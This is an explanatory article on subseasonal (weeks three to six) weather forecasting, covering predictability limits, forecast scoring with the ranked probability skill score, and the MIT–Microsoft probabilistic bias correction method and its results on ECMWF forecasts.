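# Correcting or replacing weather models beyond two weeks: the MIT–Microsoft bias-correction result and fully learned AI forecasters

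## How are forecasts for three to six weeks ahead made and scored?

A subseasonal forecast covers about two to six weeks ahead and usually gives weekly averages or totals instead of daily weather. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, October 2026) presents probabilistic bias correction (PBC), a small machine-learning method that corrects recurring errors in an existing model's forecasts. The team, which includes researchers from Microsoft, MIT and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), used PBC to double the average skill of ECMWF's AI model and to improve on the physics-based model's standard forecasts of temperature, rain and pressure over at least about nine-tenths of the map.

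Anyone who builds forecasts at this range can keep an existing model and train a small correction on its past mistakes, or train a large model that learns the whole forecast from past weather. They can also do both, because PBC corrects AI models as well as physics-based ones.

### Why day-by-day prediction fades

Every forecast starts from an imperfect estimate of today's weather. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that in a fluid with motions of many sizes, two states that differ only by an observational error will, within a finite time, become no more alike than two states picked at random, however small the error. In its strict sense, the butterfly effect refers to this finite limit. The smallest motions are the fastest, so an error in a single thundercloud can double within hours, then spread to the surrounding storm system,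 and eventually to the large waves in the wind that steer weather across continents. Better measurements remove error mainly at the small scales, where it grows back soonest, so each improvement extends the forecast range by less than the one before.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows eightfold in fifteen days. The limit was uncertain from the start. According to the historical review *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, one set of runs in the Charney report lost all predictability in the Northern Hemisphere after 19 to 29 days, depending on the shape of the initial error, and Lorenz's own estimate was "perhaps three weeks". Lorenz (1975)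 later wrote that we know from theory that predictability decays, but not how fast.

Vonich and Hakim collect newer estimates, which are only a little longer. If forecasters could cut today's starting errors tenfold, mid-latitude forecasts would stay skillful to about day 15. In experiments with very detailed models, the limit is about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. An average over many runs stays useful to about day 23.

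Vonich and Hakim got much further, but their method requires knowing the outcome in advance, so it is not a forecast. For 732 start times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a learned weather model from Google DeepMind, to bring its output as close as possible to the weather that followed. Ten-day errors fell by 86% on average, and in a subset of 61 cases some skill lasted to day 33. When they put the same starting conditions into another learned model, Pangu-Weather, errors fell by at most 21%, which suggests that much of the adjustment made up for GraphCast's own faults. It is also unclear how far a result from a learned model applies to the atmosphere. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found no butterfly effect in the learned models that they trained on standard weather data. The tiniest perturbations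 grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models, but slowly and at a steady rate in these learned models. This slower growth presumably makes a model easier to steer toward a known outcome.

Nobody can yet predict in real time which day a storm will arrive in week three. Forecasters instead give odds for a whole week, because averaging over seven days removes much of the noise from individual storms. For example, an ECMWF forecast from 29 November 2026 leaned toward a mild Christmas week in most of Europe, about 1°C above normal. ECMWF presented this as a shift in likelihood, not a precise prediction.

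### What can still shift the odds

The best-known source of information at this range is the Madden–Julian Oscillation (MJO), a large region of organised thunderstorms that usually forms over the Indian Ocean and moves east along the tropics over several weeks. Its storms heat the upper air, which sets off Rossby waves (large meanders in the winds) that change the weather far from the equator, as *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts* (2024) explains. The MJO affects monsoons, tropical cyclones near the Americas and the pressure pattern over the North Atlantic. According to ECMWF's *Sub-seasonal range forecasts*, models can predict the oscillation itself well beyond day 20, and forecasts are typically more reliable if an MJO event is already under way when they start.

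The stratosphere, the layer above the weather, is another source of predictability. In winter, strong westerly winds circle the pole there. Occasionally they weaken sharply or reverse within days while the air warms, which meteorologists call a sudden stratospheric warming. The disturbance can spread downward and alter surface weather for weeks. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) attributes predictability at this range largely to how well a model represents the MJO and these warmings, both of which occur only a few times a year. Forecast skill therefore varies from week to week. Some starting conditions offer what *An Earth-System-Oriented View of the S2S Predictability of North American Weather Regimes* (2024) calls "forecasts of opportunity", but in many other weeks there is little basis for a forecast.

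Slowly changing parts of the climate system are another source of predictability. Lorenz gave El Niño, a months-long warming of the tropical Pacific, as an example of something predictable more than a month ahead. *Subseasonal prediction with and without a well-represented stratosphere in CESM1* (Richter, Pegion and colleagues, 2020) lists soil moisture, snowpack, sea ice and ocean heat as sources. Each changes more slowly than the air and affects it from below. For instance, dry ground loses less heat to evaporation, so the air above it warms faster. Sea ice keeps the ocean's heat from reaching the air.

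Researchers disagree about how much these slow influences contribute within six weeks. Richter, King and colleagues used a forecasting system built on CESM2, an American climate model, to separate the effects of the starting states of the atmosphere, ocean and land. Most of the skill for surface temperature in weeks three and four came from the atmosphere, and the ocean became important only after week four. The starting state of the land contributed nothing in weeks three to six, and the forecasts improved when the researchers replaced it with a long-term average. Judith Berner led a newer study with the same climate model, which the research collaboration M2LInES reports in *Quantifying sources of subseasonal prediction skill in CESM2 within a perfect modelling framework*. That study found that soil moisture and snow dominate predictability over land beyond four weeks, followed by the ocean.

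Most of the conflict may arise because the experiments measured different things. Berner's team tested how well the model could predict its own simulated weather, so neither the starting data nor the model could be wrong. Richter's team tested forecasts of the real world. If soil moisture helps in the ideal case but hurts in practice, the likely causes are poor soil data or a poor representation of how land and air interact. M2LInES says both need improvement, and improving them may recover some of the missing skill. ECMWF is less optimistic about the present situation, saying that after about two weeks most of the information in the starting state has gone, while the influence of ocean and land is still weak.

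### Models that produce the forecast

A dynamical model forecasts the weather by solving equations for the physics of the atmosphere, ocean and land, step by step on a grid. ECMWF runs its subseasonal model once a day, out to day 46, with grid points about 36 km apart and 137 vertical levels. The model's atmosphere exchanges heat and moisture with a simulated ocean and land surface, which allows slowly changing conditions such as El Niño to influence the forecast.

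For each forecast, ECMWF produces an ensemble of 101 model runs, called members. One starts from its best estimate of the current weather, and the other 100 are perturbed, meaning they have small changes to the starting state and the model's physics. The spread of the members gives the probabilities. If 30 of 100 members have a week warmer than some threshold, the simplest forecast is a 30% chance of exceeding it. A larger ensemble makes unlikely outcomes easier to estimate, and ECMWF increased the number of perturbed members from 50 to 100 when it moved from two forecasts a week to one a day.

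A fully learned forecaster is a model that produces the forecast itself after training on past weather, with no dynamical forecast as input. Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe the usual design. A neural network takes the state of the global atmosphere $\mathbf{x}$ at time $t$ and returns the state a short time later:

$$\mathbf{x}(t+\Delta t) = \mathcal{NN}_{\theta}(\mathbf{x}(t))$$

Here $\Delta t$ is usually 6 to 24 hours, and $\theta$ is the set of numbers that training adjusts. To reach week four, the program feeds each output back in as the next input. The training data are about 40 years of reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a dynamical model. The standard reanalysis is ECMWF's ERA5, which goes back to 1940.

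The length of the time step strongly affects how long a forecast stays skilful. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared versions of Huawei's Pangu-Weather that use different steps. Forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days with a 24-hour step, but for only 2.0 days with a one-hour step. Their explanation is that a network trained on widely spaced snapshots learns how small, fast motions affect the large ones without reproducing the rapid error growth of the small ones.

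People often call learned models "end-to-end", in either of two senses. In the loose sense, one network does everything between today's weather and the forecast. Learned models, like dynamical ones, usually start from an analysis, an estimate of today's weather at every grid point. Forecast centres make it by blending observations from satellites, balloons and ground stations with a short run of a dynamical model, which fills the gaps between the observations. A network that learns from reanalysis and starts from an analysis therefore depends on a physics-based model for both its training data and its starting point. In the strict sense, an end-to-end system is an observation-to-forecast model, which takes raw measurements as input and so needs no physics-based estimate of today's weather. ECMWF's subseasonal AI model, AIFS-SUBS, is end-to-end only in the loose sense, because ECMWF trained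 it on the ERA5 reanalysis and on its own operational analyses.

### Correcting a forecast after the model has run

Post-processing means correcting or recalibrating forecasts after the model has finished running. PBC is a form of post-processing. It is also a hybrid, the term for any system that adds machine learning to dynamical forecasts. Post-processing can most easily remove biases, which are errors that recur from one forecast to the next and vary with place, season and lead time. In seasonal forecasts, a bias can be comparable in size to the year-to-year variation in seasonal average weather, according to ECMWF's *SEAS5 user guide* (2017). Forecast centres measure biases by producing hindcasts, in which they run today's model from dates in past years and already know the weather that followed.

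The standard correction, operational debiasing, judges each forecast against the model's own hindcast climate instead of the observed one. ECMWF makes hindcasts with 11 members from every odd-numbered date in the month, for each of the past 20 years, and pools those from start dates near the forecast's. ECMWF's *Creation of SUBS-M-Climate* gives five start dates, hence 20 × 5 × 11 = 1,100 values, although its own example lists nine, and Guan and colleagues used nine (1,980 values) when they reproduced the procedure. Four thresholds divide these values into five equal groups, and the debiased forecast is the share of the current forecast's members in each group. If the model always runs two degrees too cold over Oklahoma in week three, the thresholds are also two degrees too low, and the error cancels. Debiasing does not help if the members agree with one another too closely, or if the model's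 warm weeks have little to do with real ones, because, unlike PBC, it does not learn from comparing past forecasts with the weather that followed.

### How the score works

Scoring a probability forecast requires categories and a baseline. Guan and colleagues follow the rules of the AI Weather Quest, ECMWF's real-time forecasting competition. The forecasts cover average temperature, total precipitation and average sea-level pressure on a 1.5-degree grid, for days 19–25 (week three) and days 26–32 (week four). They are scored against ERA5. The main evidence for PBC therefore stops at day 32, although the subseasonal range runs to about day 42.

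The baseline is climatology, the historical distribution of weather for that place and time of year. ECMWF's *Evaluation System* builds it from 100 observations, taken on five dates around the target date in each of 20 past years. Four thresholds split them into quintiles, five equally likely ranges from coldest to warmest or driest to wettest. A forecast based only on climatology gives each quintile a 20% chance.

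The ranked probability score (RPS) measures the error of one forecast at one place. Let $F(k)$ be the forecast probability that the weather lands in quintile $k$ or lower, and let $O(k)$ be 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. Then

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \big(F(k) - O(k)\big)^2$$

Because the probabilities are cumulative, the error is smaller when the forecast puts its weight closer to the quintile that occurs. If the fifth quintile occurs, for example, putting the weight on the fourth is a smaller error than putting it on the first. The fifth term is always zero because $F(5)$ and $O(5)$ both equal 1. For climatology, $F(k)$ is $k/5$.

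The ranked probability skill score (RPSS) compares the forecast's error with that of climatology, after adding up both over all dates and places:

$$\text{RPSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum \text{RPS}_{\text{forecast}}}{\sum \text{RPS}_{\text{climatology}}}$$

The sums weight each grid cell by its area. A perfect forecast scores 1, one as accurate as climatology scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Take a forecast that leans warm and gives the five quintiles, from coldest to warmest, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%. The cumulative probabilities are 0.10, 0.25, 0.45, 0.70 and 1. If the week turns out to be in the warmest fifth, $O(k)$ is 0 for the first four thresholds, and

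$$\text{RPS} = 0.10^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.45^2 + 0.70^2 = 0.765$$

Climatology gets $0.2^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1.20$, so the forecast scores $1 - 0.765/1.20$, or +0.36. If the coldest fifth occurs instead, the forecast's error is $0.90^2 + 0.75^2 + 0.55^2 + 0.30^2 = 1.765$ and the score is −0.47. The full set of outcomes looks like this:

| Quintile that occurs | Error of climatology | Error of the forecast | Skill score |
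|---|---|---|---|
| Coldest | 1.20 | 1.765 | −0.47 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.965 | −0.61 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.465 | −0.16 |
| Fourth | 0.60 | 0.365 | +0.39 |
| Warmest | 1.20 | 0.765 | +0.36 |

A single week's score is mostly luck, so forecasts are judged on their average score. Suppose the stated odds are exactly right, and over many such forecasts the coldest fifth occurs 10% of the time, the warmest 30%, and so on. The average error is then 0.735, against 0.80 for climatology. That is a skill of only 0.08, even though the forecast correctly rates the warmest fifth three times as likely as the coldest. Issuing the same forecast every week when all five quintiles occur equally often would give an average error of 0.865 and a skill of −0.08. A model with a warm bias makes a similar error, so an ensemble that contains real information can still score below climatology.

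Subseasonal scores look small for this reason. Climatology's error, averaged over the five equally likely outcomes, is 0.80. AIFS-SUBS averaged a skill of 0.03 in 2025 before correction, which lowers that error only to 0.776. A skill of 0.10 would lower it to 0.72.

In MIT's announcement, *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, Winn (2026) wrote that the method "doubled forecasting accuracy" for a gold-standard model, but the doubling Guan and colleagues report for AIFS-SUBS is in skill, the margin over climatology, which rose from about 0.03 to 0.06. On the scale above, that lowers the average error from 0.776 to 0.752. Winn also wrote that forecasts at this range now beat climatology "for the first time", but ECMWF's debiased dynamical model already had a skill of 0.07 to 0.10 for temperature over 2016–2024.

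## How does probabilistic bias correction work?

PBC grew out of simpler corrections that some of its researchers had been developing since 2017, when they entered an American forecasting contest.

### From the Forecast Rodeo to adaptive bias correction

The U.S. Bureau of Reclamation, a federal water agency, launched the Subseasonal Climate Forecast Rodeo in December 2016. According to the bureau's *Sub-Seasonal Climate Forecast Rodeo Symposium*, teams spent a year forecasting western U.S. temperature and precipitation in real time for weeks 3–4 and weeks 5–6. To win a cash prize, they had to beat existing forecasts. Beardsley, who coordinated the bureau's prize competitions, lists two benchmarks: the 32-member ensemble of CFSv2, the U.S. government's operational model, and damped persistence, which assumes that the current departure from normal will continue but shrink.

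*Sub-Seasonal Climate Forecast Rodeo Winners Announced* lists Jessica Hwang and Paulo Orenstein, then at Stanford, among the winners. *Improving Subseasonal Forecasting in the Western U.S. with Machine Learning* (Hwang, Orenstein and Cohen, 2018) describes their approach, which combined two regression models. The first selected its predictors from a large collection of weather measurements and dynamical forecasts. The second used only past observations of the quantity it was predicting. According to Microsoft's *Improving Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, each model alone outperformed debiased CFSv2, even though the second had no dynamical input. CFSv2 was easier to beat than ECMWF's model, which has been considerably more skilful over the United States. The team concluded that learned and physics-based forecasts have complementary strengths, and began to combine them.

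Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues introduced the building blocks of PBC in the 2021 paper *Learned Benchmarks for Subseasonal Forecasting*. The paper presented three deliberately simple models: a learned correction of CFSv2, an adaptive version of climatology, and Persistence++, a regression that combined CFSv2 forecasts with recent measurements. Across the contiguous United States, these models did better than the deep-learning methods the team tested.

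Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues (2022) then averaged the forecasts of three models of this kind in a method called adaptive bias correction (ABC). Their paper, *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting*, appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2023. Dynamical++ takes the dynamical model's forecast and adds the average gap between past observations and past forecasts for that place and time of year. Climatology++ ignores the dynamical model and returns a historical average or median. Persistence++ is the regression described earlier. The team applied ABC to ECMWF's model and seven others, and after correction the weaker models did nearly as well as ECMWF's. They inferred that much of the difference between the models came from systematic errors, which a correction can remove.

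ABC corrected single-valued forecasts, such as a two-week average temperature of 14°C. The team scored it with the Rodeo's measure, a correlation between the forecast map $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ and the observed map $\mathbf{y}$ after subtracting the normal values $\mathbf{c}$ from both:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\langle \hat{\mathbf{y}} - \mathbf{c},\; \mathbf{y} - \mathbf{c} \rangle}{\lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}} - \mathbf{c} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{y} - \mathbf{c} \rVert}$$

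This score measures whether a forecast puts warm and cold areas in the right places. Doubling every predicted departure from normal leaves the score unchanged, so it does not penalise overconfidence. ABC raised ECMWF's skill on this measure by 40 to 90%, but those percentages cannot be compared with gains in RPSS.

Mouatadid and colleagues got probabilities from ABC by training it on the ensemble average and then applying the learned correction to each member. This improved the probabilities. But if the members are two degrees too cold and also too similar, adding two degrees to each fixes only the cold bias. They wrote in the same paper that a correction trained directly on a probabilistic score would be ideal, and PBC is trained that way.

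### From an ensemble to four probabilities

PBC begins by counting. For each grid cell, let $q(1)$ to $q(4)$ be the quintile thresholds of the observed climatology. If the ensemble has $M$ members and member $m$ predicts a weekly value $\hat{y}_m$, the starting forecast is the share of members below each threshold:

$$F(k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\,[\hat{y}_m < q(k)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The thresholds can also come from the model's own hindcasts, in which case PBC starts from the operationally debiased forecast.

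After this step only four numbers per cell remain, since $F(5)$ is always 1. PBC no longer uses the individual members or the weather patterns in them. It also treats each cell, variable and lead time separately.

The step simplifies the learning problem a good deal. The RPS has one squared-error term for each threshold, so minimizing every term minimizes the whole score. Doing so for each term is an ordinary statistical problem of predicting a 0-or-1 outcome with the least squared error. Guan and colleagues use two small models for this, Debias++ and Persistence++, which run in parallel on the same starting forecast.

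### Debias++

Debias++ is the probabilistic counterpart of Dynamical++. It subtracts the average error that the model has made in the past for the same cell, season and threshold. If $W$ is the set of past dates in a window around the target's time of year, the corrected probability is

$$F_{\text{D}}(k) = F(k) - \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{s \in W}\big(F_s(k) - O_s(k)\big)$$

Suppose the model gives a 12% chance that a week in late January will fall in the coldest fifth for one cell. Suppose also that its forecasts of that outcome at this time of year have averaged 10%, but such weeks have occurred 22% of the time. The average error is $0.10 - 0.22 = -0.12$, so Debias++ raises the forecast from 12% to 24%.

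Subtracting the average error lowers the mean squared error over the past forecasts in the window more than subtracting any other constant would. If the average error is $b$, the reduction is exactly $b^2$. In the example, that is 0.0144, about a tenth of climatology's mean squared error at this threshold ($0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$). How much the correction improves the next forecast depends on whether the model keeps making the same error.

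A window of 14 days on either side of the date covers 29 days of each past year, and the average over so few forecasts is noisy, especially because neighbouring weeks resemble each other. Widening the window to 35 days on either side covers 71 days a year, which steadies the average but mixes in errors from a different part of the season. Debias++ chooses whichever of 14, 28 or 35 days would have scored best over the last three years.

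Debias++ is limited because it changes every forecast for a given cell and date by the same amount, however confident the ensemble is. Suppose a model's forecast probability for the coldest fifth alternates between 0% and 40%, while the true chance is always 20%. The average forecast is 20%, which matches the observed frequency, so Debias++ makes no correction. But the swings are noise, and they make the forecasts score worse than climatology.

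### Persistence++

Persistence++ can deal with that case, because it can reduce the weight on the model's forecast. For each cell and threshold it fits a linear regression with a constant and four inputs:

$$F_{\text{P}}(k) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, C(k) + \beta_2\, O_{\text{recent}}(k) + \beta_3\, O_{\text{earlier}}(k) + \beta_4\, F(k)$$

$C(k)$ is the share of the past 20 years in which the week starting on the same calendar date fell below the threshold. This share can differ from $k/5$ because each year's thresholds come from the 20 years before it. Where the climate is warming, for example, the share below the coldest threshold, $C(1)$, is less than 0.20. Climatology in this form therefore contains some information about the trend.

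The two $O$ terms are lagged observations. $O_{\text{recent}}(k)$ is 1 if the latest complete week before the forecast was below its threshold, and 0 otherwise. $O_{\text{earlier}}(k)$ is the same indicator for a week about one lead time further back, or roughly two and a half weeks earlier for a week-three forecast. These terms let the regression account for influences that last for weeks, such as dry soil or a warm patch of ocean, without soil or ocean measurements.

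The five coefficients are those that would have given the smallest squared error on past dates. $\beta_4$ is large in cells where the ensemble has been informative and close to zero where it has been little better than noise, so the result there is mostly climatology. For the model that alternates between 0% and 40%, the regression would put no weight on the forecast and return 20% every time.

In the illustrative cell, suppose the constant is zero and the weights are 0.6 on climatology, 0.05 on each lagged observation and 0.3 on the forecast. Climatology is 0.20, last week was in the coldest fifth and the earlier week was not. Then

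$$F_{\text{P}}(1) = 0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.05 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.12 = 0.206$$

The program clips any result below 0 or above 1. The regression has five coefficients for each of four thresholds, or 20 per cell for each variable and lead time. Ordinary least squares calculates them directly, without training a neural network.

Because Persistence++ is linear and works one cell at a time, it cannot learn to give a forecast more weight when the MJO is active, or use information about a cold spell in a neighboring cell. These conditions can affect its output only to the extent that the dynamical model's ensemble already reflects them.

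### Repairing the probabilities

Both models estimate the probability of falling below each of the four thresholds separately, so the results can be inconsistent. In the illustrative cell, Debias++ might give 0.45 for the second threshold and 0.41 for the third. Any week below the second threshold is also below the third, so these values would imply a probability of −0.04 for the middle fifth.

PBC repairs such cases with isotonic regression, which replaces a list of numbers with the closest list, by squared distance, that never decreases. Here it averages the two out-of-order values, so 0.45 and 0.41 both become 0.43. The middle fifth then has a probability of zero, which is unrealistic, but averaging with Persistence++ usually raises it.

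This repair can never worsen the score, whatever the weather does. The contribution of the two thresholds to the RPS shows it for the example:

| Quintile that occurs | Error with 0.45, 0.41 | Error with 0.43, 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| Coldest or second | 0.6506 | 0.6498 |
| Middle | 0.5506 | 0.5098 |
| Fourth or warmest | 0.3706 | 0.3698 |

The general proof is geometric. The RPS is the squared distance between the list of forecast probabilities $F$ and the list of outcomes $O$. Any possible outcome is a run of zeros followed by a run of ones, so it never decreases. The lists that never decrease form a convex set, meaning that a mixture of any two of them also belongs to the set. Moving from a point outside a convex set to the nearest point $P$ inside it brings you closer to every point of the set, and the outcome is one of those points:

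$$\lVert F - O \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \lVert F - P \rVert^2 + \lVert P - O \rVert^2$$

The error therefore falls by at least the squared distance that the forecast moved. In the example, each value moved by 0.02, so the error must fall by at least $2 \times 0.02^2 = 0.0008$. The first and last rows of the table improve by this amount. The guarantee covers only the repair. Debias++ and Persistence++ have none because they rely on past errors continuing.

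### Averaging the two corrections

The final forecast is the plain average of the two repaired corrections. For the coldest fifth in the example cell, it is $(0.24 + 0.206)/2 = 0.223$.

Suppose the true chance is 22%. The expected squared error at this threshold is then 0.1816 for the original forecast of 0.12 and 0.1716 for the corrected one. Climatology, a forecast of 0.20, would have an expected error of 0.1720. The correction turns a forecast clearly worse than climatology into one very slightly better, and most of the improvement comes from removing the model's mistake.

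Averaging helps for a reason that is easy to write down. If the two corrections are $a$ and $b$ and the outcome is $o$, then

$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2} - o\right)^2 = \frac{(a-o)^2 + (b-o)^2}{2} - \frac{(a-b)^2}{4}$$

The error of the average is never larger than the average of the two errors, and the advantage grows the more the corrections disagree. The average can still be less accurate than the better correction, so averaging helps mainly when nobody knows in advance which correction will be better. PBC uses fixed, equal weights, although Microsoft says some of the same researchers had earlier developed algorithms that adjust the weights of several models as new results arrive.

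Guan and colleagues also tested the components separately on ECMWF's dynamical model over 2016–2024. Debias++ and Persistence++ each improved the raw forecasts for every variable and lead time.

### Retraining every day

The team refits PBC each day, which is practical because the models are small. For each test forecast, they used only the observations and model forecasts available on the day of issue. A week-four forecast covers days 26 to 32, so the team can't measure its error until about a month after its start. On 5 December, for example, the newest week-four forecast with a known outcome dates from the beginning of November.

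Daily refitting lets the correction follow gradual changes in the climate and the forecast model, although a sudden change takes time to show up in the averages. The rule about available data keeps future weather out of the fitted coefficients, but the researchers could still have chosen settings such as the list of window lengths or the number of lagged weeks after seeing results for some of the test years. Forecasts submitted before the weather happens do not have this weakness, which is one reason to enter a real-time competition.

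### PoET, a larger correction

For the competition, the team combined PBC with a much larger post-processing model called PoET (Post-processing of Ensembles with Transformers). *Improving medium-range ensemble weather forecasts with hierarchical ensemble transformers* (Ben Bouallègue, Weyn and colleagues, 2023) introduced PoET, a neural network that takes in a whole ensemble and corrects each member.

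PoET combines a U-Net with transformer blocks. The U-Net processes the weather maps at successively coarser scales and then rebuilds them in full detail, and the transformer blocks sit inside it at three scales. Transformers are the design behind today's language models, where their main operation, attention, relates each word in a text to the others. PoET uses attention to relate the ensemble members to each other. For each pair of members, the block calculates how similar they are and turns the similarities into weights. It then adjusts each member using a weighted combination of information from all of them. A member that is much colder than the rest can therefore get a different correction from one in the middle of the group.

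The attention calculation doesn't require a fixed number of ensemble members, so Ben Bouallègue and colleagues could train PoET on 11-member hindcasts and then apply it to 51-member operational forecasts. This is useful because forecast centres have many years of small hindcast ensembles but far fewer years of large operational ones.

PoET also uses more information than PBC. To correct surface temperature, the original version takes in temperature at two heights, the winds and pressure pattern higher up, and cloud cover, along with fixed maps of terrain and coastlines and the amount of incoming sunlight. The training target is ERA5, and the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is a form of the continuous ranked probability score. For an ensemble of values $x_1, \dots, x_M$ and an outcome $y$, this is

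$$\text{CRPS} = \underset{i}{\operatorname{mean}}\,|x_i - y| \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\underset{i,\,j}{\operatorname{mean}}\,|x_i - x_j|$$

The first part is the average distance between the ensemble members and the outcome. The second subtracts half the average distance between the members. A tightly packed ensemble gets almost no deduction, so it scores well only if it is close to the outcome. For temperature, the team used a version of the score that assumes a bell-shaped distribution.

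The original PoET corrected forecasts up to four days ahead. It improved temperature forecasts by about 20% and precipitation forecasts by about 2%, compared with the raw ensemble. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, which corrects each member with three numbers fitted for each grid point, lead time and time of year:

$$\hat{x}_i = \alpha + \beta\,\bar{x} + \gamma\,(x_i - \bar{x})$$

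Here $\bar{x}$ is the ensemble average, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ correct its bias, and $\gamma$ stretches or shrinks the spread. For temperature, this formula achieved nearly the same improvement as PoET in the same places, so the researchers suggested that the network had mostly reproduced a local climatological correction. PoET was still better almost everywhere. A version of PoET with temperature as its only weather input kept about two-thirds of that advantage, so the other weather variables supplied the rest. These results cover the first four days, when the raw ensemble is still skilful, and the two methods may compare differently in week three.

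For subseasonal forecasts, Guan and colleagues used a version of PoET with about 27 million parameters, which works on weekly values and is trained on ECMWF's hindcasts. It still produces a set of complete weather maps, which matters to users who need consistent scenarios. A hydrologist, for example, may want to know whether the upper and lower parts of a river basin will be wet in the same week. PBC can't show this because it gives separate odds for each cell.

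PoET outputs an ensemble, so PBC can correct it like any other. The program counts how many of PoET's corrected members lie below each threshold and then applies Debias++ and Persistence++ as before. The team calls the result PBC-PoET and calls the version that starts from the uncorrected dynamical ensemble PBC-ECMWF. PBC improved PoET's forecasts for every variable and lead time in 2024, so the larger network had left some predictable errors uncorrected.

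### What went into MicroDuet

MicroDuet, the team's entry in the AI Weather Quest, draws on PBC-ECMWF and PBC-PoET. For each variable and lead time, Guan and colleagues considered three options: PBC-ECMWF alone, PBC-PoET alone, or an equal average of the two. They chose whichever had the highest RPSS in 2024, and the choice was the same for week three and week four:

| Variable | Forecast that MicroDuet uses |
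|---|---|
| Temperature | Equal average of PBC-ECMWF and PBC-PoET |
| Precipitation | PBC-ECMWF alone |
| Sea-level pressure | PBC-PoET alone |

MicroDuet's temperature forecast averages the two versions, but its precipitation forecast doesn't use PoET, although *AI Weather Quest*, MicroEnsemble's page about its entry, describes MicroDuet as a combination of PBC and PoET. A single year is also a short record for choosing between forecasts with close scores, because it contains only about a hundred start dates in these tests, and many of them share the same weather patterns. Still, choosing among three coarse options instead of finely tuning weights left little room to overfit to 2024.

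Every part of MicroDuet starts from ECMWF's dynamical ensemble. The team also applied PBC to AIFS-SUBS, ECMWF's fully learned forecaster, but did not include that version in its competition entry.

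## How much did the correction improve physics-based forecasts?

In the main test of PBC, Guan and colleagues applied it to nine years of past forecasts from ECMWF's dynamical model. They corrected each forecast as if on the day it was issued, then scored the result against the weather that followed.

### Nine years of past forecasts

The test has 939 target weeks between 2016 and 2024, each starting on a Monday or a Friday. For most of that period, ECMWF ran its 51-member subseasonal ensemble only on Mondays and Thursdays. Day 19 of a Monday forecast is a Friday, and day 19 of a Thursday forecast is a Monday. The team kept these target days after ECMWF began daily forecasts in June 2023.

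They evaluated each forecast by the AI Weather Quest's rules for weeks three and four, using ERA5 as the truth and grid cells about 165 km wide at the equator. They scored temperature and precipitation only in cells that are at least half land, and pressure everywhere. For precipitation, they also left out cells so dry that about four in five past weeks had no rain, since quintiles have little meaning there.

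The MIT–Microsoft study compared the raw ensemble, the operationally debiased ensemble and the ensemble corrected with PBC. All three forecasts come from the same model runs, so any difference in skill is due to the processing.

| Variable | Raw ensemble | Debiased ensemble | Gain from PBC over debiased | Grid cells that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Worse than climatology | 0.07 to 0.10 | 26–37% | 91–92% |
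| Sea-level pressure | Worse than climatology | 0.06 to 0.11 | 16–32% | 89–91% |
| Precipitation | Slightly better than climatology | Close to zero | From near zero to clearly positive | 98% |

A percentage gain over the debiased forecasts means little for precipitation, because their skill is so close to zero. PBC roughly tripled precipitation skill compared with the raw ensemble.

The percentage gains for temperature and pressure are relative to the uncorrected forecasts' small margin over climatology. If the larger percentage gain goes with the lower starting skill, PBC raised temperature skill from 0.10 to about 0.126 in one week and from 0.07 to about 0.096 in the other, and forecast error fell by a little under 3% in both.

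Suppose every forecast has the same shape as the warm-leaning example used earlier to explain the score, with odds that rise or fall evenly from the coldest fifth to the warmest, and that the odds are always right. A skill of 0.10 then corresponds to a 31% chance of the favoured extreme fifth and a 9% chance of the opposite one. At 0.126, the chances are about 32.5% and 7.5%. Nobody would notice the difference in a single week, but an electricity company or reservoir operator that acts on such odds every week for years might.

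The shares of grid cells that improved show that the gains are widespread, but a cell counts as improved however small its gain. Neighbouring cells also share the same weather, so their results aren't independent. The 98% for precipitation is also less impressive than it looks, because wherever the debiased forecast is worse than climatology, a method that ignored the forecast and returned climatology would count as an improvement. PBC must be doing more than that, because its average precipitation skill is positive and climatology's is zero.

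PBC beat both the raw and the debiased forecasts in every season. The target weeks overlap by three or four days, so the 939 weeks contain much less information than 939 independent trials would. Guan and colleagues account for this in their significance tests with a block bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples runs of consecutive dates instead of single dates.

For temperature and pressure, PBC relies partly on operational debiasing, because its Persistence++ component starts from the debiased probabilities. The comparison for those variables therefore mainly shows that debiasing plus learning beats debiasing alone. For precipitation, both parts of PBC start from the raw probabilities.

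The gain in rainfall forecasts could also be smaller when checked against local rain gauges. PBC is trained to match ERA5 and scored against it, but ERA5's rainfall comes mostly from short runs of a weather model, not from gauges. Some of what PBC learns about precipitation may therefore be ERA5's own biases.

### Which component helped most

Debias++ and Persistence++ each beat the raw ensemble on their own, but this is a weak test for temperature and pressure, where the raw ensemble performs worse than climatology. Persistence++ contributed most of the improvement over the debiased forecast.

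This makes sense because Debias++ and operational debiasing both remove a recurring error, so a centre that has done one has less left to fix with the other, while Persistence++ also reweights the ensemble and adds recent observations and climatology. The test does not show how much each of those inputs matters, because the team removed whole components rather than individual regression terms.

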